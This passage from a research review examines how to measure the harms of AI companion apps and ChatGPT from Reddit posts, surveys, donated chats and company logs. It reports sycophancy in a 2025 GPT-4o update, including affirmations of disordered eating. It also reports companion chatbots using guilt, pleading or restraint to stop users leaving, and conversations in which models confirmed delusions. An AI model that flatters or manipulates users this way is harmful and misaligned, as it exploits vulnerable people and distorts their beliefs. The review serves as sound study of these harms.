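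Estimates of how much of Reddit is AI-written depend on the period and the kind of text. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector on long posts and comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 large subreddits, and flagged a text only if the detector was almost certain. AI-written text was rare overall but reached as much as 9% in some communities in some months. Sensitive communities such as r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had very little, which is reassuring for research on distress.

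r/teenagers had one of the highest rates of comments flagged as machine-generated, peaking at 8.46% in February 2023. La Cava and colleagues think teenagers adopted the new tools early. But they report high rates there throughout the study period, which began almost eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so some of the flagged comments were probably false alarms. The detector flags predictable text, which includes copied jokes and song lyrics.

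Newer figures come from Pangram Labs, which makes AI detectors. Its browser extension scans what people scroll past, and some users agreed to share the results. Between April and June 2026, the extension classified 11.6% of Reddit posts as AI-written but 98.1% of replies as human-written, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* puts the fully AI-written share of Reddit items at 3% for those of 50 to 250 words and 13% for longer ones.

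According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X are flooded with AI spam, browsing data suggests*, data from a browser extension may be more useful than a count of everything online because it measures what people actually see. This is a drawback for research on harm, since the extension's users probably saw many popular posts and few from a small forum for people trying to quit chatbots.

Most studies of harm collect posts but not comments, so they draw on the part of Reddit where Pangram found more AI-written text. At Pangram's rate of 11.6%, about 67,000 of the 575,000 posts that Rowe and colleagues collected would be AI-written. The real number could be much lower, since the rate in their subreddits may differ and their collection starts in January 2025, well before Pangram's data begins.

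Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, measured the change in the share of AI-written posts between 2021–2022 and 2024–2025, rather than the total. The share rose by two to three percentage points more in communities that give practical advice than in hobby communities. Comments showed no such difference, which fits Pangram's finding that people mostly write their own replies.

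An AI-written post can still be true. Someone with limited English may ask ChatGPT to tidy up an honest account of their experience. Deleting every post that a detector flags as AI-written would remove such accounts, along with human writing that the detector misclassified. Ibrahim and Zaki note that detectors have a documented bias against non-native English speakers. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5% of Reddit posts in general.

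That difference is small, at four extra posts per thousand. The larger problem is that a detector cannot tell a polished true story from an invented one. The best approach is to run the analysis with and without the flagged posts. If the result changes, someone should read those posts before the team publishes it.

### Correcting for the people who are missing

A team that collects posts from several communities and reports each one separately can see how much the choice of community matters. A study of companion chatbots could include r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, r/ChatbotAddiction and a general forum about ChatGPT. If the team needs a combined figure, it can limit how many posts it takes from each community so that the largest doesn't dominate. Ibrahim and Zaki, for example, sampled at most 100 posts per community per month. But people who never post are missing from every community's posts, so agreement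 between communities doesn't prove that the figure is right.

Keeping one random post per author stops a few people from dominating the totals, but it also discards follow-up posts, which are often the only evidence that someone recovered or relapsed. Counting each author once for each harm they report across all their posts avoids this loss, although people with several accounts will still count more than once.

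Comparison communities show what is normal on Reddit. If 15% of posts on an AI companion forum mentioned loneliness, researchers would need the share on an unrelated forum, such as one about houseplants, to judge whether that was high. Comparisons over time need more care, because communities also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts in communities devoted to casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT appeared. But those communities had already been shrinking at about 18% a year relative to the same hobby communities, so the drop doesn't by itself show that people were taking their questions to a chatbot.

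Survey researchers often correct a lopsided sample by weighting, or counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. By Pew Research Center's figures, a Reddit user with no education beyond high school would count about 2.7 times as much as a college graduate. But Reddit users rarely state their education or age in their posts, so a team would have to guess them. The surveys also give different estimates of how many people use Reddit. And weighting can't correct for the absence of a group that contributed no posts, such as young children.

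Even perfect weights would not solve the main problem, which is that harm itself affects who posts. Suppose that in the companion app example, the rate of harm and the posting rates were the same in every age group. Weighting the posters by age would still give 17%, although the true figure is 2%.

It is more honest to report a range. Of the app's 100,000 users, 590 posted and 100 of those reported harm. If we take the posters at their word but assume nothing about the 99,410 people who didn't post, the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.5%. The upper figure is useless, but the lower one is useful because a hundred people reporting the same serious harm is reason enough to investigate the product, even if nobody else was affected.

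Researchers can narrow the range by stating an assumption about who posts. If harmed users are 1 to 20 times as likely to post as other users, then a harm rate of 17% among posters corresponds to a rate of between 1% and 17% among all users. Readers who disagree with that assumption can substitute their own numbers.

A survey could replace the assumption with a measurement by asking the app's users whether they had been harmed and whether they had ever posted about the app. At the rates in the example, a survey of 10,000 users would find about 200 harmed people, of whom ten had posted. With only ten such posters, the estimated ratio could fall anywhere from about 5 to 20, which would narrow the range for the true rate to between 1% and 4%. The survey would also measure the rate of harm directly, so the team would not need the forum estimate at first. The ratio would be useful in later months,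 when the team had new posts but no new survey.

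## Testing whether the AI system caused the change

A survey that reached every Replika user might find that they are lonelier than other people, but it would not show that Replika made them lonely. Suppose someone starts talking to a chatbot every night, and six months later posts about feeling hopeless. The chatbot may have caused the distress, for example by taking up evenings that used to go to friends. The distress may have come first and led the person to the chatbot. Or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both.

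More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, and they call for different remedies. If lonely people seek out chatbots that do them no harm, restricting the chatbots would leave them just as lonely and take away a comfort. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that earlier studies of dependence on companion chatbots could not rule out existing distress or an unknown common cause.

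A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers who have only posts must either find a good comparison group or wait for a company to change its product.

### Matching and difference-in-differences

Matching means comparing chatbot users with non-users who looked similar beforehand. Researchers often combine many traits into a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone with those traits would be in the user group, and then compare users and non-users with similar scores. Matching accounts only for traits that researchers can observe. For example, two people may write equally gloomy posts even though one of them is about to get divorced and hasn't mentioned it in the posts.

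Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. In this invented example, the percentages are the share of each group's posts that sound lonely:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika users | 4% | 6% | +2 points |
| Comparison users | 3% | 4% | +1 point |

The estimated effect is 2 − 1, or one percentage point. Looking only at Replika users would have given an estimate of two points, and so would comparing the two groups only in the second year. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a bad winter. Comparing changes instead of levels removes the gap that existed between the groups from the start.

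The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Replika the figure for its users would also have risen by one point, from 4% to 5%. A divorce that led someone to download Replika would break this assumption and make Replika look worse than it is, because that person's posts would have become lonelier anyway. The error can also favor the chatbot, because people who download one at their lowest point will often recover somewhat without it.

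### Replika users before and after joining a forum

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied both methods to Replika. From 47,923 posts on r/replika, they identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", which they took as a sign of active use. They used each person's first post or comment in any of seven Replika subreddits as the start of treatment, meaning exposure to Replika. They collected everything the person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after that date.

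The analysis covered nearly 2,000 Replika users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. One comparison group came from forums for the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and another from r/movies and r/aww, a forum for cute pictures. Members of the second group had no start date, so the researchers assigned them dates with the same spread over time as the Replika users' dates. They matched people on how often they posted, the words they used and how often their earlier posts had sounded lonely, depressed, anxious or suicidal.

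| Language | Comparison group | Matched "effect" | Standardised difference | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Users of other AI | +106% | 0.19 | 0.58% |
| | General Reddit users | +63% | 0.14 | 0.44% |
| Suicidal ideation | Users of other AI | +28% | 0.12 | 0.95% |
| | General Reddit users | +38% | 0.19 | 0.61% |
| Depression | Users of other AI | −5%* | −0.04 | 1.83% |
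| | General Reddit users | +15% | 0.18 | 1.67% |
| Anxiety | Users of other AI | −20% | −0.18 | 0.28%* |
| | General Reddit users | +10%* | 0.09 | 0.54% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The other two columns show that the difference is small, though the 106% figure could be misread as a doubling of loneliness. The standardised difference is the gap between the groups divided by the typical variation between people. It is 0.19 here, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Replika user would have a larger increase than a randomly chosen comparison user about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

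The last column is probably in percentage points. It also gives 149% for a readability score, which makes sense only as a rise of about 1.5 points, multiplied by 100. If so, 0.58% means about six extra lonely-sounding posts per thousand.

Most of the loneliness gap also seems to come from declines in the comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues list a change of 0.03 for Replika users, −0.47 for users of other AI and −0.30 for general Reddit users. They don't state the units, but the numbers look like proportional changes, since 1.03 divided by 0.53 is 1.94, a 94% increase, which is not far from the reported 106%. If so, lonely language rose by only about 3% among Replika users while it fell by almost half among users of other AI.

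Matching may have produced part of that fall. If Replika users already sounded lonelier than most people, the matched comparison users would have been lonelier than most people on their own forums. Some of them would have been only temporarily lonely, and their language would have returned to normal afterwards. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same column shows anxious language among users of other AI rising by about a third.

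The evidence on suicidal language is somewhat stronger. Such language rose by about 12% among Replika users and fell in both comparison groups, and both methods show the same direction of effect. The methods give different results for anxiety when Replika users are compared with users of other AI. The matched comparison shows that Replika users became less anxious, while difference-in-differences shows no clear change. The results in the full table are less consistent than those for loneliness and suicidal language alone.

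### What the Replika comparison measures

Someone may have used Replika for a year before first posting on a Replika forum, in which case the "before" year already includes any effect of the app. The study therefore measures what happens after people start posting, and they may start because something has just gone wrong.

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play for thousands of users at once. The search for users covered posts from January 2023 onward, so it probably included many people whose first post was a protest against the change. Their posts over the following year would reflect the loss of the feature as well as the effects of using Replika. Repeating the analysis without anyone who joined that February or March would show how much this affected the results.

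A more basic problem is that the outcomes come from classifiers that look for single words and short phrases. They were trained to detect distress using forums such as r/lonely, r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. They would probably label a sentence like "I was so lonely before I met my Rep" as lonely, although it describes relief. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in tests, so they make far more errors than the six posts per thousand in question. These errors cancel out only if they affect both groups equally, before and after.

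The rise in lonely posts may not mean that users became lonelier, because posts about Replika can themselves count as outcomes. A user's posts on Replika forums all fall in the second year by definition. Yuan and colleagues collected users' entire timelines and do not mention leaving these posts out. If a tenth of a user's later posts were on Replika forums, and the classifier flagged those posts as lonely six percentage points more often than the rest, the overall share of lonely posts would rise by 0.6 points, which is enough to produce the reported effect. Language about other people and relationships also rose by about 13% relative to both comparison groups, as one would expect if users had started writing about a companion. Rerunning the analysis without posts from the seven Replika forums would be an easy check.

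The researchers checked the parallel trends assumption by looking at smoothed graphs of the year before treatment. These graphs can show a large gap opening between the groups, but a drift of a few posts per thousand would be hard to see.

The first version of the study included interviews with 15 users of AI companions, and the CHI 2026 version has 18. Some of what they said supports the idea that a companion can worsen isolation. One person no longer saw a need for friends because Replika was enough, and described trying to go out but ending up in bed, chatting. Another, however, used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with a friend. Participants also often said they had turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup, which fits the rival explanation that distress came before companion use.

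The later version also adds 13,383 people from forums for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are a better comparison for Replika users than Alexa owners are, but the results table has only one column for users of other AI, so readers can't compare Replika users with this new group alone.

Aalto University calls the work one of the first causal, long-term examinations of its kind, but the paper says it cannot establish true causality or rule out the effects of other events in users' lives. The paper is right, because the results are consistent with a small harmful effect of Replika but also with no effect, if people joined the forum at a difficult time and then wrote about their companions.

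### Product changes as natural experiments

An abrupt product change can be a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that affects people regardless of how they were already feeling. Users choose when to start using a chatbot but not when the company changes it. If thousands of them become distressed in the week of an update, separate personal problems, such as divorces, are unlikely to explain it.

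On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Replika chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts from the 33 days before that date with 9,721 posts from the following 26 days, all from subreddits with "replika" in their names.

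Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. To allow for the time of year, the researchers compared the change with the same weeks in 2022. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by one point in 2022, a difference-in-differences of 12 points. A later Replika update that added a feature called Ask Replika brought no such rise, so users do not dislike every change.

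Posts about mental health rose from 4 to 63, almost sixteenfold, but the total number of posts also grew, so their share rose about fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. Because the starting count was only four posts, the true increase in share could plausibly be anything from about twofold to more than tenfold.

The negative posts also include complaints from customers who wanted a refund. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of a later product change, quotes one person who cried all morning and another who found the new model worse at reasoning. Both comments would get a negative sentiment score, though they describe different reactions.

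The episode is also unusual because users lost sexual or erotic role-play, which was the main subject of less than 8% of posts about relationships with AI companions in *Me and My Bot* (2026). Companionship and romance were each about six times as common.

### Pooling nineteen product changes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more general pattern. The researchers compiled 30 changes to companion chatbots between February 2023 and May 2026, including the Replika update, the withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT-4o model and Character.AI's limits for under-18s. They could find a clear date and enough posts for 19 of the changes, which gave them about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 subreddits.

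Their method, an interrupted time series, uses the trend before an event to predict what would have happened without it. They based each prediction on the 90 days before the change and measured how far the actual data differed from it over the two weeks after. To account for events unrelated to companions, they added daily data from r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa.

| Language | Average immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
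|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1% to +25% |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +21% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +12% |

If 2% of posts had sounded suicidal before a change, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise the share to about 2.2%. The intervals range from almost no change, or a slight fall, to a substantial rise. The study found no clear average increase in loneliness or depression.

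Changes that removed something central to the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, raised the odds of suicidal expression 1.46 times as much as other changes did, though the interval runs from 1.10 to 1.91. If another change raised the odds by 10%, a change of this kind would be expected to raise them by about 60%. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations. These findings are useful to a company planning an update, but 19 events are few for comparing four risk factors at once.

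The choice of events also inflates the average. Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a documented negative reaction or users lost access altogether. They wanted to exclude trivial updates, but this rule also excludes important changes that users accepted calmly. The average describes changes that upset people, so a company can't use it to predict the effect of its next update.

The study also does not independently confirm the earlier one on Replika users, because four of the five researchers worked on both and both use the same kind of classifier. If the classifiers mislabel angry posts about an update as distress, both studies will contain the same error.

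### GPT-4o and Character.AI

The withdrawal of GPT-4o could be a better test than the Replika update because it happened twice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. If distress rose at the removal, fell at the return and rose again at the retirement, the pattern would be hard to explain as coincidence. The Google-led study of harm from AI found spikes in posts about grief in both months, which fits this pattern, but counts of posts don't show whether people's mental health changed.

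Most studies that focus on GPT-4o don't test whether the model caused harm. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and coded why people wanted the model back. The hashtag grew out of the protest, so the posts provide no baseline from before the model's removal. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses an interrupted time series to study the subreddit r/MyBoyfriendIsAI around GPT-5's release, but it measures the mood and topics of posts, which are only loosely related to harm.

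Do and colleagues assign each event a single start date and don't model a later reversal separately. Their main results average over all the events, so they don't show the effect of losing GPT-4o separately.

Character.AI's limits for under-18s are even harder to study. The company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors by late November, and it first cut their chat time to two hours a day. Distress could therefore have begun with the announcement, the time limit or the ban. Do and colleagues found no clear sign that changes affecting children or other vulnerable groups had worse effects, but this is weak evidence that they didn't. Adults also post on r/CharacterAI, which dilutes any change among teenagers, and teenagers who lose the chatbot may stop visiting the forum.

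The age limit provides a natural comparison group because it applied to 17-year-olds but not to 19-year-olds. Both groups used the same product and saw the same news. If researchers could follow people who had stated their age before October 2025, they could subtract the change among young adults from the change among minors. This would give a much better estimate than a comparison with r/movies. They would have to count how many people in each group stopped posting, and they might find too few people to detect anything but a large effect.

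### Grief over a lost chatbot

If users grieve when a chatbot disappears, it mattered to them. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. These are predictions from people recruited through the company's own channels, but the reaction in February 2023 suggests that many users were sincere.

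Users' grief at losing a chatbot does not show that using it had been bad for them. Removing a chatbot shows how its loss affects people who are already attached to it. To find out whether their earlier use was harmful, we would need to know how they would have fared if they had never started, which a removal cannot show. One person in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, but someone whose chatbot had gradually replaced all their friends might grieve just as much and describe the chatbot just as warmly.

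Later effects are more informative. If former users were seeing more of their friends six months after a removal than before it, the chatbot had probably been reducing the time they spent with friends. If they were still worse off, it had probably been helping them, or losing it had done lasting damage. The two-week window in *Disrupted Companionship* is too short to distinguish these cases, and the Replika data end in February 2023, before the company restored erotic role-play for existing users in March.

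The grief still matters, because the removal itself can be a post-deployment harm. Product changes are much better evidence of that harm than of any effect of ordinary use.

### News coverage

A news story can multiply the number of posts about a harm without anyone new being harmed. It brings curious outsiders to a forum and prompts existing members to post about old problems, sometimes under a new name such as "addiction". Studies of product changes are especially prone to this problem because the changes often make the news. For example, Replika users faced both a regulator's order and the loss of a feature around 3 February 2023, and press coverage followed.

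The response to a crisis can also distort the measurements. Moderators of Reddit's Replika forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines after the update. A program that counts posts with the word "suicide" would include the moderators' posts and any posts that quoted them.

Using the share of posts instead of the number removes part of the problem, as with the mental health posts about Replika, but news can also change the share if the people it attracts write mostly about the harm. Timing is a better check, because coverage can't cause a rise that began before it. Namvarpour and colleagues found that the share of Replika's app reviews complaining of sexual harassment peaked just before the media took up the subject and fell after the company restricted sexual features. News coverage therefore did not cause the peak, although the fall could be partly due to users leaving after they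 had complained.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar argument about emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The number of posts on that subject began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release and long before the issue drew public attention. Later coverage therefore can't have caused the early rise, but publicity for GPT-4o itself might have, by bringing in new users. Some of the posts also came from people who were glad of the support.

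Researchers can also look for a week when chatbots were in the news but the product stayed the same. If posts about distress rise as much in that week as after an update, the update probably wasn't responsible. The Ask Replika comparison doesn't test this, because it involved a product change without a scandal. Forums for other companion apps would be better controls than r/movies because their members see much of the same coverage, though some may have moved there from the app that changed.

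The most convincing check is to follow the same people. A team could include only accounts that were active on a forum before the event and record when each person says the trouble began. If the rise in reports disappears once newcomers and old experiences are excluded, the news probably caused it.

Even then, a change in the platform may explain the result. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026) compared posts disclosing mental health problems before and after Twitter's change of ownership. Anxious language in those posts fell by 24% and sad language by 18%, with no significant change in control posts. Users may have felt better or become more guarded, or the most distressed may have left. A difference-in-differences analysis would have shown a large apparent improvement in mental health, because the control posts did not change in the same way. The study of Replika users could have a similar problem,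 because the period it covers includes Reddit's 2023 restrictions on outside access.

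## Comparing forum evidence with laboratory tests, chat logs and surveys

Laboratory tests, chat logs and surveys each fill some of the gaps that forum posts leave, but their results are easy to misread when compared because each measures a different population. For example, published figures on emotional reliance on chatbots range from 0.15% to 63.2%. The lower figure is a share of all ChatGPT users in a given week, while the higher is a share of conversations that users of companion apps donated to researchers.

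### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory evaluation, researchers give a model prompts or scenarios they have written and grade the replies. They know exactly what the "user" said, can send the same words to every model, and can repeat the test after each update.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built such a test from forum posts. They found 698 posts on r/ChatGPT containing the word "companion", picked 53 detailed personal accounts, and coded what the users described, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 prompts showing the same behaviours. In one, the user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. Google's Gemma-3 replied that this brightened its day, while Anthropic's Claude encouraged the user to nurture their human relationships too. Across the test, all four models tested reinforced companionship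 much more often than they set boundaries.

That result does not measure the rate of harm, because offering to be there any time counts as reinforcing companionship, and many lonely users would welcome that offer. The score also depends on the mix of prompts, which may not match what real users write. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

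*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a similar test by OpenAI of its own models. An updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's own guidelines in 97% of difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who judged replies to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% doesn't mean that nearly every clinician would approve of the replies.

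Most tests still grade single replies. A kind answer to a sad message is usually right, but it may become a problem when it is the two-hundredth that month and the user has stopped calling anyone else. *CompanionBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by testing models over several turns, in Chinese and English. It tries to distinguish real support, which includes challenging a user when needed, from merely sounding warm. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom even though they were the most immersive.

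Developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the things to improve. OpenAI has also announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but simulations don't show what happens to a person's friendships over a year.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

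Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

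Users soon noticed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

The case supports monitoring what users say, since a fault that every formal test had missed became obvious within three days of release. It is weaker support for monitoring forums in particular, because OpenAI says it was watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but does not say how much public complaints contributed.

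The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably amplified the shift towards agreeable replies. A thumbs-up records only that a reply pleased someone at the time. Writing a forum post takes longer, and the writer may have compared several replies or read other people's complaints first. Users could also compare the new model with the one they had used the week before, and fewer might have complained if ChatGPT had flattered them from the start.

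### Saying goodbye to companion apps

The r/replika screenshots can't show how often a companion app pressures users to stay, because hardly anyone posts a screenshot of an ordinary goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp measured this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) by saying goodbye to six popular apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two researchers coded the chatbot's reply.

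Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative by the researchers' definition. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, so developers can evidently avoid such replies.

The audit's definition of manipulation is broad. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might. Replies involving restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm, made up about 5% of all replies from the five apps. The audit also doesn't show what the companies intended. On Character.AI, users write the characters, so a clingy reply may come from a character's script rather than from anything the company designed to keep people online.

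The 37.4% also covers only conversations in which the user said goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found that users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of real conversations with other chatbots. If people use the five apps in the same way, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative farewell.

The team then tested whether the replies worked. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones based on the audit. In another, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they were to criticise the app publicly or warn others about it.

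| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to warn others (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 35.5 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 35.6 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 39.2 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 52.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 62.1 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 67.3 |

All five tactics kept people talking, mainly through curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Hinting at one more thing worked best by far. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but were no more inclined to warn others. If real users react the same way, forums will contain many complaints about pleading and grabbing and few about the tactic that holds people longest. However, participants read about only one goodbye, and regular users who meet the same trick every night may grow tired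 of it.

Some participants in the first experiment complained in public. One posted a screenshot on Reddit, and others joined in to call the chatbot clingy and possessive. The screenshot and the annoyance were genuine, but the chatbot belonged to the researchers, who had written its farewell. Anyone who mined that thread without reading the context would have mistaken it for a complaint about a deployed product.

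### Donated chats

Donated chats show both sides of a conversation without the cropping that makes screenshots hard to interpret. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chats donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. After removing chats that were only role-play, they had 114 conversations from 110 people.

They coded signs of emotional overreliance separately from relational harm. Emotional overreliance is the team's term for reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy, and they coded 14 behaviours that may signal it. Relational harm was an adverse outcome, such as distress or lost confidence, that the conversation linked to the chatbot. Distress that a user already felt about a divorce, for example, did not count.

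Overreliance behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%) but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%), so at least 60 of the 72 with overreliance behaviours contained no visible harm.

The 63.2% figure does not show that most of these people were dependent. The most widespread behaviour, found in 58 conversations, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. One user, for example, asked to hear about the chatbot's life as a spy. The more intense behaviour was concentrated in a few people, with five conversations containing 61% of all the turns coded for overreliance.

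A forum post can show that someone relies on a chatbot without showing whether it harms them. For example, a user may write that they tell their chatbot everything and trust its advice, but not say whether they are worse off. Reliance and harm look inseparable on forums for people trying to quit chatbots, and a codebook with a single label for "dependence" carries that impression into the results.

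Behaviours and harms are not fully separate in this study. Emotional dependence on the AI is one of the 14 behaviours, and "dependency", which appears in six conversations, is one of the harms. Some of the overlap between reliance and harm therefore comes from the labelling.

The harm figure could be too high or too low. The most common label, "negative emotions", covers some mild cases, such as a user who felt sad to be confiding in an AI. But the logs can also miss serious harm, because a user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show a friendship fading. Of the 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed to donate their chats, and those with the most painful or embarrassing ones may have refused.

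### Company logs

Companies can examine conversations by people who would never post, donate a chat or answer a survey. In October 2025, OpenAI published three estimates for ChatGPT:

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
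| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row. Such small percentages are also hard to measure. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, which is two thirds of the published figure for attachment. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says its estimates may change materially.

The yearly share also can't be calculated from the weekly one. If the same people use ChatGPT every week, the share who show signs of attachment at least once in a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people show them each week, to nearly 8%, if different people do. OpenAI could work out the yearly share by following accounts over time, but it has published only the weekly one.

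Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts conversations instead of users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for disempowerment, which it defines as a person ending up holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their values. One model screened out irrelevant chats, a second rated the rest, and the researchers worked from summaries to protect users' privacy.

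A chat log rarely shows a user's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. The team also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

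These rates partly reflect what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If programmers switched to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if the remaining conversations were no more dangerous than before.

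Users' ratings suggest which of these harms get reported on forums. In a separate set of rated conversations, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they had adopted a distorted belief, and less often than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Someone who regrets a message they sent to an ex-partner on a chatbot's advice may well post about it. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that their family is spying on them seems less likely to complain, because they probably think the chatbot was the only one who listened.

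Company data also has gaps. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who expressed regret in a new chat a week later, and they consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound. Their accuracy check was lenient because it used a four-level scale and counted ratings one level apart, such as "moderate" and "severe", as a match. The model met this standard more than 95% of the time. Anthropic published its prompts, so other companies can repeat the study on their own logs, but outsiders cannot rerun it on Claude's logs.

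### Surveys

Surveys can reach people who don't use chatbots, which makes them the best source on how common companionship use is. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the past twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, and most used general assistants such as ChatGPT. In US surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues, 10% of adults said they turn to chatbots for advice or emotional support, but only 4% said they do so for companionship. Among US teenagers, 12% use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and another report, cited by Kirk and colleagues, puts companionship use as high as 70%.

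Much of the spread comes from how each survey defines companionship. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that studied r/replika) measured it in three ways among 1,131 US users of Character.AI. When people had to choose their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% picked companionship. When they described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a model classified as companionship.

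The last figure is the least reliable. The paper also reports that only 47.8% of donors whose main purpose was something else had such a conversation. Both numbers could be right only if at least 86% of donors had chosen companionship as their main purpose, which is unlikely because so few people in the whole survey did.

In the same survey, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, although people who used chatbots more overall reported higher well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, so those who did may have been unhappy before they started.

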